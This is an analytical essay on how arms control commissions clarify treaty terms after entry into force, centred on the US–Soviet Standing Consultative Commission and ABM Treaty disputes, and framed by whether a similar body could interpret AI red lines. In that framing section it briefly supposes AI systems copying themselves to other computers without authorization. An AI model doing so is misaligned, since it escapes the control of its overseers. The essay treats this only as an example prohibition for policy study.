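# How arms control bodies settle treaty definitions after entry into force, and whether a similar commission could interpret AI red lines

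## What a treaty body can do to a definition

Arms control treaties ban or limit weapons, so they have to define them. A treaty limiting tanks, for example, needs a definition of a tank. Governments then build, move and rename equipment for decades while the text stays the same, and eventually they disagree over whether it covers a particular object, activity or purpose. Most of the major treaties therefore set up a treaty body, which is a commission, council or conference where the parties meet after the treaty has entered into force (become legally binding). This body can often clarify a word without renegotiating the treaty. How far it may go depends partly on its mandate and partly on the general law of treaties.

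### Why the words stop being clear

New technology is the obvious reason a definition needs interpreting later, because drafters describe the equipment they know. The US–Soviet *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. By including the word "currently", the drafters acknowledged that the list might change.

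Negotiators also leave some terms undefined on purpose, because insisting on a definition that the other side rejects could prevent an agreement. Even when a definition is good, a party can keep an object, change its label, location or stated purpose, and then argue that the treaty no longer covers it.

The ABM Treaty used the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" to help define interceptors and radars, and also to forbid certain tests of other equipment, such as air defense missiles, but it did not say what the phrase meant. Seven weeks before signature, the US delegation asked for a common understanding and listed the test events it would count as testing in an ABM mode. The official record, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), includes that list among the unilateral statements and shows no Soviet reply beside it. So when the treaty entered into force in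 October 1972, the parties had no shared interpretation of the phrase, even though the legality of some tests depended on it.

### From consultation to amendment

The least formal option is consultation. The ABM Treaty required the two sides to set up a Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) and use it to "consider" compliance questions and ambiguous situations. Under the SCC's regulations, either commissioner could raise any matter within the SCC's competence at a meeting, or write to the other between sessions. The SCC could not impose sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes. Such consultations have no legal force, but they may still end a dispute if the only real question is what a new radar is for.

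An agreed statement is a text in which the parties jointly record how they read a treaty term. In 1972 the heads of delegation initialed seven of them. One defined a radar's "potential" as its mean emitted power in watts times its antenna area in square meters, and barred phased-array radars above three million on that measure, with listed exceptions. The same record contains looser "common understandings", which are exchanges of remarks. In May 1971, the US delegation said that a ban on mobile systems would rule out launchers and radars that were not permanent fixed types. It raised the point again in January 1972, and in April the Soviet delegation replied in one sentence that there was a general common understanding on the matter. The parties reached no such understanding on "tested in an ABM mode" before signature.

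Those papers date from the negotiation, but a treaty body can produce the same sort of text years later, and the parties can make it binding. Under New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear arms, that body was the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). A February 2012 agreement on demonstrations of missile telemetry equipment took effect on signature and was to last as long as the treaty (U.S. Department of Defense, 2012). It also referred any ambiguity about the demonstrations back to the BCC.

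When a treaty has dozens of parties, the nearest equivalent is a conference decision. The legal weight of these decisions varies a good deal.

The next tool is a technical change to an annex. Treaty drafters often put the parts most likely to need updating, such as lists of substances, into an annex with a simpler procedure for changes. Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect unless parties object within a set time. Under an opt-out rule, a party that dislikes the change can exempt itself. This tool changes the text itself, not just how it is interpreted, but only within the annex. New START applied a version of this idea to all its definitions. The treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty* places them in Part One of a separate Protocol. The parties could use the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) to change the Protocol if this did not affect substantive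 rights or obligations.

Amendment is the most demanding option because it changes the treaty itself and normally needs ratification, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol that cut the permitted ABM deployment areas from two to one each. It did not take effect until 1976, although neither side disputed what it meant.

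One of the 1972 agreed statements combined the lightest tool, discussion, with the heaviest, amendment. If ABM systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, the parties would discuss specific limits on them in the commission and then agree on those limits through the amendment article. The commission could not set the limits by itself.

### The rules of interpretation

The general rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms, read in good faith, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 31(3), an interpreter "shall" also take into account (a) any subsequent agreement between the parties on the treaty's interpretation or application, and (b) subsequent practice in applying the treaty that establishes their agreement on what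 it means. These rules are also customary law, so they apply to states outside the Convention and to treaties that predate its entry into force, including the ABM Treaty.

Article 31 does not specify in detail what counts as such an agreement. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, gives the fullest answer in its *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), which contains thirteen conclusions and a long commentary. The UN General Assembly annexed the conclusions to its resolution *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) and commended them to states.

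The conclusions are fairly encouraging for a treaty body. A subsequent agreement is an "authentic" means of interpretation because it is evidence of what the parties understand the treaty to mean. It needs no special form and need not be legally binding, but it does require a common understanding that the parties know of and accept. Its weight depends on how clear and specific it is. The weight of subsequent practice also depends on whether the parties repeat it. Silence can count as acceptance of a practice, but only when the circumstances call for a reaction.

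A later agreement is "authentic" but not conclusive, so an interpreter must weigh it with the text, the context and the purpose. Practice by only some of the parties counts only as a supplementary means under Article 32, which an interpreter may consult but does not have to. If the parties merely settle on a practical arrangement to get past a dispute, or agree not to apply a provision for a while, they have not taken a position on what the provision means. This matters for commissions because a working arrangement is often the easiest thing to get.

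All the parties together can replace one agreed reading with another. The International Law Commission argues that a single party that changes its mind normally cannot undo the agreed reading, because good faith protects the expectations that the reading created. The Commission is less firm about understandings that rest on practice alone. If one party clearly disavows such an understanding, the practice becomes much less significant from that date on.

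### Consensus is not the same as agreement

Conclusion 11 deals with conferences of states parties, which are meetings to review or implement a treaty. A conference decision counts as a subsequent agreement in so far as it expresses "agreement in substance" on interpretation, whatever the procedure used to adopt it, "including adoption by consensus". The commentary explains that the drafters added the last phrase as a warning about consensus, although it reads like an endorsement.

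Consensus means that a body adopts a text without a vote and without any party formally objecting, so each party can block adoption. But a state can also let a text through while rejecting what it says, to preserve good relations or because it expects to ignore the text. Presiding officers have even declared consensus over an open objection. In 2002, Australia formally objected to guiding principles on invasive species under the Convention on Biological Diversity, and the president of the conference declared them adopted anyway. The Commission considers that a decision adopted over such an objection cannot be a subsequent agreement. Conference decisions usually offer a range of options for implementing a treaty, and such decisions might not interpret the treaty either.

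Majority voting prevents a minority from blocking a decision. But if some parties voted against the decision, it lacks the agreement of all the parties that Article 31(3) requires, and it may count only as a supplementary means of interpretation. The International Court of Justice made a similar distinction in its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, saying that the whaling commission's non-binding resolutions may bear on the interpretation of the whaling treaty when states adopt them by consensus or unanimously. Outvoted states can therefore accept that a decision is procedurally valid and still deny that it changed what they had agreed to. They have much less room to make that argument where the treaty itself gives the body power to decide the matter by vote.

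### Where interpretation ends

The distinction between interpretation and amendment matters in practice because amending a treaty involves parliaments and ratification. Under Conclusion 7, parties that agree on something in applying a treaty are presumed to intend to interpret it, not to amend it. Courts tend to allow the parties a wide scope for interpretation, which may even go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words, and are reluctant to find that the parties have amended the treaty.

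The London Dumping Convention of 1972, on waste at sea, shows how far a treaty body can go in interpreting a definition. In 1990 its parties resolved that the convention was the right place to deal with radioactive waste put under the seabed from ships. Legal scholars have described this as expanding the definition of "dumping". Three years later the parties amended an annex, building on the resolution, and the Commission treats that amendment as confirming that the resolution was an agreed interpretation from the start.

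Practice without an express agreement has less scope to change a treaty. An early draft of the Vienna Convention would have let subsequent practice modify a treaty, but the negotiating conference deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Courts have since disagreed. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body refuses any reading that would modify an obligation, while the European Court of Human Rights has accepted that states' near-complete abandonment of the death penalty strongly indicated an amendment of its convention. The Commission concludes that the treaty itself governs the question first, but concedes that in practice the boundary between interpretation and modification is sometimes "difficult, if not impossible, to fix".

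Drafters can give a treaty's body more or less latitude over definitions, and they can choose terms whose meaning they expect to evolve, a possibility that Conclusion 8 recognizes. Once a body is at work, the law will seldom prevent it from adopting a reading that every party wants, and the harder task is getting all the parties to want the same one.

### Five bodies compared

The cases come from five bodies. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) set the composition and meeting schedule of the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The Joint Consultative Group (JCG) belongs to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment. The JCG decides by consensus, according to a congressional report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The *Joint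 Consultative Group* page of the OSCE, Europe's regional security organization, lists resolving "differences in interpretation" among the group's aims. The rules of the Joint Consultative Group (1991) rotated the chair after every two weeks of meetings, so the position carried little power.

The other multilateral bodies are the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and the review conferences of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The last body is the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) of New START.

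| Body | Members | Decision rule | Meetings | Confidentiality | Power to change technical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCC | United States, Soviet Union | Both must agree | At least twice a year | Private unless both commissioners consent to publication | None over the treaty; could agree dismantling procedures |
| JCG | 30 states, before Russia's withdrawal in 2023 | Consensus | At least twice a year | Closed sessions | Updates the lists of existing equipment types |
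| BWC review conference | All parties | Consensus in practice; a vote is possible as a last resort | About every five years | Final documents public | None; the convention has no technical annexes |
| OPCW | All parties in the Conference; 41 on the Executive Council | Consensus sought; otherwise two-thirds | Conference yearly; Council several times a year | Conference decisions public; special rules protect sensitive data | Technical annex changes pass if no party objects to the Council's recommendation; otherwise the Conference decides |
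| BCC | United States, Russia | Both must agree | At least twice a year unless agreed otherwise | Work confidential; written agreements public unless agreed otherwise | Protocol and annexes, if substantive rights and obligations stay the same |

In the two bilateral commissions, there is little difference between consensus and agreement, because a text that both governments sign is an agreement between all the parties. The BWC, by contrast, has a large membership, long intervals between meetings and no annex to adjust, so its parties can change their shared reading of the convention only through conference texts. They have tried to meet more often. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2024 Meeting of States Parties* (2024) records a decision to hold three-day meetings every year from 2023 to 2026.

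The OPCW also differs legally from the other four because its Conference is an organ of an international organization. Conclusion 12 therefore applies to it instead of Conclusion 11, and allows the organization's own practice to contribute to interpretation alongside whatever the member states agree among themselves. The OPCW is also the only one of the five whose members regularly risk losing a vote on substance.

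### The question for AI

An AI red line is a proposed international prohibition on a specified AI behavior, capability or use. For example, a red line could ban AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without authorization, or training runs above a FLOP threshold, which is a limit on the total number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) a computer performs during training.

Any such ban would depend on words like "copy", "authorization" and "training run", and developers would keep changing the systems those words apply to. A treaty body could in principle use every tool described here, from a quiet question between delegates to a revised annex. The arms control record since 1972 offers some evidence on whether it could do so in time, and whether its readings would hold against a party with a strong reason to reject them. The relevant facts in each case are what was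 unclear, who had the power to decide, what the parties agreed, and whether they kept to it.

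## The US–Soviet commission and the phrase "tested in an ABM mode", 1972–1985

The ABM Treaty limited defenses against long-range nuclear missiles so that neither side would need to build more missiles to get through them. Each country could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, until a 1974 protocol limited each to one of the two. A country could have at most 100 launchers in a defended area and up to 15 more at test ranges. The treaty did not limit defenses against aircraft, which the Soviet Union had spread across much of its territory.

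That left a way around the limits. Like an ABM system, an air defense battery has missiles, launchers and radars. If Soviet engineers upgraded their air defenses to hit incoming warheads, the Soviet Union would have a nationwide missile defense without building anything called an ABM. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* therefore barred the parties from giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode".

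The ban on testing mattered more in practice. Capability is hard to judge from outside a country, but satellites and distant radars can observe tests, and no military would rely on an air defense missile against warheads without testing it first. Article II also used the phrase, defining an ABM interceptor as a missile built and deployed for that role "or of a type tested in an ABM mode". On a strict reading, one test could make every missile of that type an ABM interceptor, and most of those already deployed would then be illegal. But the treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode".

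### How the commission worked

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing, is the fullest public account of the SCC. SALT I, the first round of US–Soviet strategic arms talks, produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The witnesses at the hearing were Robert Buchheim, then the US commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, who had held the post from 1973 to 1976.

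Article XIII directed the commission to consider compliance questions and ambiguous situations, and Graybeal stressed that both were important. Because the mandate covered ambiguous situations, one government could ask about a radar without accusing the other of a violation.

Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it wanted. They met in Geneva, usually alternating between the Soviet mission and an annex of the American one, and the commissioners took turns presiding. Neither commissioner decided much alone. On the US side, intelligence analysts reported suspicious activity, an interagency group studied it, and the president chose whether to raise it. Graybeal inferred from the Soviet replies that sensitive questions went to the top leaders in Moscow too.

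The minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) show how the commissioners and their capitals divided the work. At 10:30 p.m. on June 18, 1974, the Soviet deputy commissioner telephoned Graybeal to say that word had come from Moscow. Half an hour later, at the Soviet mission, Commissioner G. I. Ustinov gave him a sentence on where the two sides could dismantle old missile submarines. Graybeal asked him to add the words "or destruction" and checked that "plants" meant what the US drafts called "major shipyards". Ustinov then said he had instructions to initial all the dismantling procedures, so that the two governments could sign them at a coming summit. Graybeal agreed and put on record that the Atlantic coast of the United States included the Gulf coast.

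Once Moscow had decided, the commission needed less than five hours to finish, and the commissioners initialed the papers after two in the morning. They agreed to tell the press only that they had met for one hour on June 18 and two hours on June 19, leaving out the times because the odd hours might start speculation.

The commission spent most of its time on this sort of work. Buchheim told the senators that compliance questions took up only a small fraction of the discussion, split about equally between the two sides' complaints. If Soviet activities began to dominate the agenda, the Soviet side would find an American activity for the US side to defend.

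### The SA-5 radar

The SA-5 was a Soviet air defense missile system. During 1973 and 1974, US intelligence observed Soviet ballistic missile tests and came to believe that an SA-5 radar had tracked the missiles. There were indications that the radar had followed them during reentry, as they came down into an ABM test range.

A State Department account of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing, gives several possible explanations. The Soviets might have used the radar as an instrument to get precise data on their own missiles. They might also have been trying to upgrade the SA-5, or collecting data for a new ABM system or one that could shoot at both aircraft and missiles. The department thought an upgrade would have required far more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system, which its analysts never saw. It still considered the activity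 ambiguous under Article VI.

The United States waited until early 1975 to raise compliance issues in the commission, at a special session it had called. Graybeal later defended the delay, saying that a government should have its facts straight before it uses such a formal body. He ranked the SA-5 radar as the most important to US security of the eight issues the United States had raised.

The Soviet side answered that it had not tested any air defense radar in an ABM mode. It added that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety (protecting the test area) or instrumentation (measuring what happens in a test).

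This was a good answer, and the Americans had helped to supply it. The US list of April 1972, in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, exempted radars "used for purposes such as range safety or instrumentation". The following month the Soviet delegation said that the treaty did not limit non-ABM radars in those uses, and the exchange was recorded as a common understanding. The US definition did not bind the Soviet Union, but Soviet lawyers could still use its exception. Graybeal told the senators that this unilateral statement "may have hurt us". Buchheim had noticed that Soviet officials described their conduct in terms that fitted a US statement without ever referring to it.

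Shortly after the exchange, the United States observed that the radar activity had stopped, though the Soviets admitted nothing. The timing suggests that the complaint had an effect, but the engineers may also have finished their work. The activity stopped more than three years before the parties agreed on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant.

A second dispute showed that the treaty's language on test ranges also needed clarification. In October 1975 the Soviets installed a new ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where their long-range missiles landed in tests. The treaty allowed test radars only at "current or additionally agreed" ranges. In 1972 the US delegation had listed the current ranges and left out Kamchatka, and the Soviet delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected the list. Moscow replied that a range with a radar had existed there when the treaty was signed. The United States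 did not consider the new radar strategically significant, but it continued the exchange until the Soviets acknowledged Kamchatka as an ABM test range and said they had only one other.

In November 1977 the two governments used the commission for the treaty's first five-year review. The communiqué of the Standing Consultative Commission (1977) said the talks were useful in clarifying "certain provisions" and that the treaty needed no amendment.

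### The 1978 agreed statement

On November 1, 1978, Buchheim and Ustinov initialed an agreed statement on Articles II, IV and VI. It defined "tested in an ABM mode" separately for each kind of equipment. The American list of 1972 was a starting point, but the final version differed from it.

| Equipment | What the US list of April 1972 would have counted | What the parties agreed to count in November 1978 |
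|---|---|---|
| Missile | A flight against a target with a strategic missile's trajectory; a flight in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range; or a flight to an altitude that made no sense for air defense | An attempt, successful or not, to intercept a strategic ballistic missile or a target that flies like one |
| Launcher | Launching an ABM interceptor | Launching an ABM interceptor |
| Radar | Measuring such a target during reentry, or making measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range | Functions such as guiding an ABM interceptor, or tracking strategic missiles while working with an ABM radar |

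The test for missiles became narrower, and the Americans gave up their altitude criterion. In return, the exception for measuring instruments became tighter. It had covered any radar used for instrumentation in 1972, but the 1978 version covered only radars "constructed and used only as instrumentation equipment". Soviet engineers had built the SA-5 radar to direct air defense missiles, so the argument Moscow relied on in 1975 would no longer have been enough.

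After the initialing each commissioner made a formal statement. Buchheim's, published as *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978), and Ustinov's, *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978), match word for word, because the two sides had agreed that the statements would form part of the understanding. They deal mostly with radars, starting with where instrumentation radars may stand:

- A phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, may stand only at an ABM test range if its potential exceeds three million on the 1972 measure.
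- A phased-array radar at or below that level that measures strategic missiles in flight may also stand at a place where test missiles land.
- A phased-array radar at or below that level that does not measure strategic missiles may stand anywhere, if its purpose is consistent with the treaty.
- A radar without a phased array may also stand anywhere, on the same condition.

The statements also cover radars that detect missiles while doing other work. Suppose an air defense radar is scanning for aircraft when a strategic missile on a test flight crosses its field of view. The radar is not guiding an interceptor or working with an ABM radar, so it does not meet the agreed criteria. The commissioners stated explicitly that such a passage "will not be equated with tracking", so the other side could not treat detection alone as evidence of an ABM test.

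Suppose the same radar locks on to the missile and follows it down. The statements list the radars for which tracking strategic missiles is a normal function: ABM radars, early warning radars, radars that follow objects in space or verify treaties, and pure instrumentation radars. Air defense radars are not on the list, but tracking alone does not clearly meet the 1978 test unless the radar is working with an ABM radar. Instead of settling such cases, the commissioners agreed that if one side had doubts about a particular radar that tracked strategic missiles, it would bring them to the commission.

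Both parties undertook to use the agreed statement from the day it was initialed, and neither legislature had to vote. The statement is a good example of a subsequent agreement, since both parties accepted a specific reading in writing. When the United States and Russia signed new agreements on missile defense in 1997, they specified that the phrase would keep its 1978 meaning.

However, it was slow. The statement came almost six and a half years after the parties signed the treaty and nearly four years after the US complaint about the SA-5.

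Graybeal told the senators that clear, mutually agreed definitions were essential, but that numerical limits on testing "in an ABM mode" could encourage the other side to design around them. He argued that general language often leaves more room to challenge an activity. The 1978 statement partly avoids his objection because it relies mainly on events, such as an attempted interception, and uses a number only for radar power.

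### The gap closed in 1985

The gap concerned test ranges where air defense equipment stood beside ABM equipment. In 1978 the parties had agreed not to test the two together. But a party might switch on an air defense radar during an ABM test for an innocent reason, such as watching for stray aircraft, and a foreign observer could not easily distinguish this from a joint test. In the 1980s the United States included such concurrent operation in its complaints about Soviet compliance.

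The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding*, signed on June 6, 1985, made the purpose irrelevant. Each party agreed not to launch strategic missiles toward an ABM test range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air defense components were operating there. The one exception was for a hostile or unidentified aircraft that appeared unexpectedly during a launch. A party that used the exception had to notify the other as soon as possible, within thirty days at most, and explain the circumstances.

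This rule was easier to check than the one it supplemented, because an observer needed to know only whether two things had happened at the same time. The exception left some room for abuse, since the party that switched on its radar would also report the stray aircraft, but frequent use would have looked suspicious.

The US government announced the signing with little fuss. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*, the second text concerned the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, and an unnamed US official said that the pair "break no new ground". That was a fair description of their effect on the treaty's obligations. It is notable, though, that the commission could still reach agreement while the two governments were in an open dispute over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk.

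### Whether secrecy helped

The SCC's privacy rule kept even the existence of the 1978 statement out of two US government accounts. In September 1979, almost a year after the two governments defined "tested in an ABM mode", the US government gave the senators an unclassified history of the SCC that mentions only "useful discussions" in 1977 and 1978 about some of the treaty's provisions. The State Department's account reports an agreement on how to establish test ranges, but its passage on the SA-5 radar does not mention a new definition.

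Buchheim thought the privacy rule was a large part of why the commission worked. In his experience, Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a closed room, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same charge in public. Graybeal argued that privacy let a government ask about an ambiguous activity before outsiders at home concluded that the treaty was collapsing. He also credited the SCC with handling the SA-5 case without revealing how US intelligence had learned of the radar.

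The record on both sides gives them some support. The Soviets had complained that prefabricated shelters over US Minuteman missile silos, each about 2,700 square feet, hid the silos from satellites. The United States insisted that the shelters were there to keep out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. Like the Soviets with the SA-5 radar, it changed its behavior while maintaining that it had complied all along. Governments can do this much more easily before they have had to defend themselves in the press.

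But the privacy was never complete. US publications speculated about Soviet violations just before the special session of 1975, which annoyed Moscow, but the SA-5 activity stopped anyway. Washington released a paper on compliance in February 1978, and the Soviets objected in March but still initialed the agreed statement in November. The two governments did not accuse each other publicly while they were still talking, and that seems to have been what mattered. This is a weaker requirement than keeping the results secret, and Graybeal himself thought the results deserved "a second look" with a view to publication.

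Critics suspected that the commission's secrecy protected violators. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) argued that Moscow had left key terms undefined to suit weapons it was about to test, and that arguing over technical details obscured this. In the 1979 hearing, Senator John Glenn worried that a US administration that had spent heavily on promoting a treaty would be reluctant to report violations of it. He also said that senators did not see the minutes of the interagency group that prepared the options. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unresolved complaint would damage the treaty more than one raised early.

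By 1976 the Soviets had fallen behind in dismantling 41 old missile launchers and missed a four-month deadline that the SCC had set. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had caught up. Graybeal called it a clear violation of the procedures, and the only one he knew of. The case does not show the SCC hiding a breach from the US government.

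The public was in a worse position because the dismantling procedures were still secret in 1979, at Soviet request. When the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that September that Moscow had exceeded its limit on submarine missile launchers and lied about it, readers could not check his claims. A CIA official, Raymond McCrory, gave the senators a detailed rebuttal behind closed doors. He said the Soviets had started dismantling enough old launchers to offset the new ones, and that there was no evidence they had broken the Interim Agreement itself. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that people are more inclined to believe a specific charge than a general assurance that everything has been resolved.

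Much of the evidence for the SCC's success comes from the two men who ran the US side, in a transcript from which officials deleted many passages. Their accounts are plausible, and Graybeal was open about failures, but neither was a neutral judge.

The critics had a better case with a Soviet missile called the SS-19. The Interim Agreement restricted "heavy" missiles without defining them, and in 1972 the Soviets had refused a US definition based on volume. According to the Heritage Foundation, the SS-19 had a volume of about 100 cubic meters, against 69 for the missile it replaced. Graybeal agreed with the critics about the motive, telling the senators that the Soviets had known the missile's size all along and would never have accepted the American limit. The United States raised the matter in the SCC in 1975, but the two sides soon moved it to the SALT II negotiations, where they eventually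 defined heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight (roughly, the payload a missile can carry). The two disputes were equally private, but they differed in that Moscow could easily turn off an SA-5 radar, while accepting the American definition of a heavy missile would have meant giving up a new weapon.

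## What the same commission could not settle, 1983–2002

A commission can help end a dispute by clarifying a treaty's wording or giving governments a place to exchange facts, but it can do much less when one of them does not want to be bound. The SCC had clarified the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" in 1978. Its three large failures also involved the treaty's wording, but the wording only partly explains them.

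### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected an unfinished ten-story radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. US analysts concluded that work on it had started several years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty required any new radar for early warning of missile attack to stand near its owner's border and face outward. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memorandum from Nitze and Timbie to the US secretary of state, explained that large radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defense, so a ban on building them inland would give the other side years of warning. A radar on the border can detect an attack, but it is badly placed to guide interceptors that protect the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood deep inside the Soviet Union and faced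 northeast across its territory.

Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Agreed Statement F, one of the seven from 1972, limited the power of phased-array radars but exempted those deployed "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space". Neither text explained how to tell a space-tracking radar from an early warning radar, and a large radar can usually do both jobs. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, accepts that the Soviets would certainly have used this radar to track satellites. But it was of the same type as the early warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, and Podvig concludes that it should have counted as an early warning radar too.

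Soviet records support that conclusion. The Soviet government had approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to extend its early warning network, and hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying it differently. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced inward to cover the northeastern missile threat. He added that the Americans had heard the space-tracking explanation many times and disputed it.

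The United States raised the matter in the SCC, but a fact sheet with President Reagan's January 1984 report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984) states that the Soviets had not met American concerns there or in other diplomatic exchanges. The report found that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty. A year later, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985) dropped "almost certainly," partly because Moscow had offered no credible alternative explanation.

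Some of Reagan's officials had little faith in the commission. "The SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle told the Los Angeles Times. "The problem is violations." Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the first Reagan administration played down the SCC and failed to use it where it could have helped. That may be true of other complaints, but more meetings probably wouldn't have helped with Krasnoyarsk, since Soviet officials were defending a reading that at least one of them knew to be wrong.

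The Soviet counterclaim raised a better question about the treaty's meaning. The Soviets objected that the United States was replacing its old early warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain with large phased-array radars. Article VI(b) allowed new early warning radars only on the edge of a party's own territory. Washington answered that it was modernizing existing radars, and the article did not make clear whether an upgrade counted as a new deployment. A commission might have settled that with an agreed statement.

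Moscow used the point for bargaining instead. In a November 1987 memorandum, *Considerations on Issues Relating to “Violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), six senior Soviet officials proposed mothballing all three radars and having both sides drop their claims. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. They suggested leaving the other American accusations to the SCC.

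The treaty's third five-year review ended without agreement in August 1988, and the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Reagan's advisers had also debated whether to call the radar a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to suspend all or part of the treaty. A staff paper attached to *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* recorded the objection that such a declaration might look weak because no agency had proposed suspending anything.

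The two foreign ministers took over the negotiation in September. Nitze and Timbie wanted the Soviets to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them. They would have let the power supply and some support structures remain if these did not shorten the time needed to build another radar there. Moscow first offered to turn the station into a space research center. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station".

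Satellites clearly established where the radar stood and which way it faced, but experts disagreed about what it was for. A group of US senators thought it would direct interceptors in battle, while Katayev's note suggests it was for early warning. An inland site was illegal in either case. *Radar Violation*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that in 1984 even prominent American supporters of arms control, including Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief US negotiator, had called the radar a violation of the treaty's "express language".

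The exemption for space tracking let Moscow defend the radar for six years. A test based on a radar's design or direction would have been harder to exploit than one based on its purpose. The Soviets had proposed sorting radars by their measurable characteristics, but American delegates to the 1988 review had instructions to refuse because such comparisons would give "only ambiguous conclusions", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. Still, the main cause was that the Soviet government wanted the radar more than it wanted to comply. It changed its mind when keeping the radar began to block agreements it valued.

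### The broad interpretation of 1985

The next challenge to the treaty came from Washington. In 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on missile defenses that included lasers and small rockets in space. How far the United States could test them depended on three texts:

- Article II defined an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic missiles, and then listed the equipment of 1972 after the words "currently consisting of".
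- Article V forbade the parties to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.
- Agreed Statement D left limits on future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" to discussion in the SCC, followed by amendment.

On the narrow interpretation, the word "currently" makes the list in Article II a set of examples. A laser on a satellite, built to destroy strategic missiles, is therefore an ABM system, and Article V forbids testing it in space. Article V does not prevent a party from testing a laser at a fixed site on land, and Statement D only ensures that nobody deploys one before the parties have agreed on limits.

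On the broad interpretation, the list in Article II is complete. Article V therefore covers only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, and the laser falls under Statement D alone. In *Weighing the Evidence*, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that Statement D would be pointless if Article V already covered new technology. They also noted that the drafters wrote "develop, test or deploy" when they meant all three. Because Statement D mentions only the obligation not to deploy, Holmes and Weinrod inferred that it allowed development and testing.

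This is a respectable argument, but the opening of Statement D counts against it. The parties adopted the statement to ensure fulfillment of "the obligation not to deploy ABM systems" outside the permitted areas. If a laser were not an ABM system, that obligation would not apply to it, and the statement would have no purpose. The statement also calls the future devices "ABM systems", which is hard to explain if the definition in Article II excludes them.

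US officials' testimony to the Senate in 1972 was less clear. When a senator asked about lasers, Gerard Smith replied that "development work, research, is not prohibited", but that deployment would require an amendment. He also testified that the treaty's ban on development began with field testing of a prototype. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) quoted both remarks in support of SDI. The first remark fits the broad interpretation if Smith meant all lasers, and the narrow one if he meant only lasers at fixed sites on land.

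The new reading did not come out of the SCC. In October 1985, McFarlane (1985) told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)* that it had come to light while officials were exploring the treaty and the negotiating record for "the boundaries of our SDI research program". McFarlane had already described it on television. After officials disagreed over it, Reagan took a middle position that month in a White House directive, *NSDD 192*. He called the broader interpretation "fully justified" but the question moot, because SDI would stay within its existing plan.

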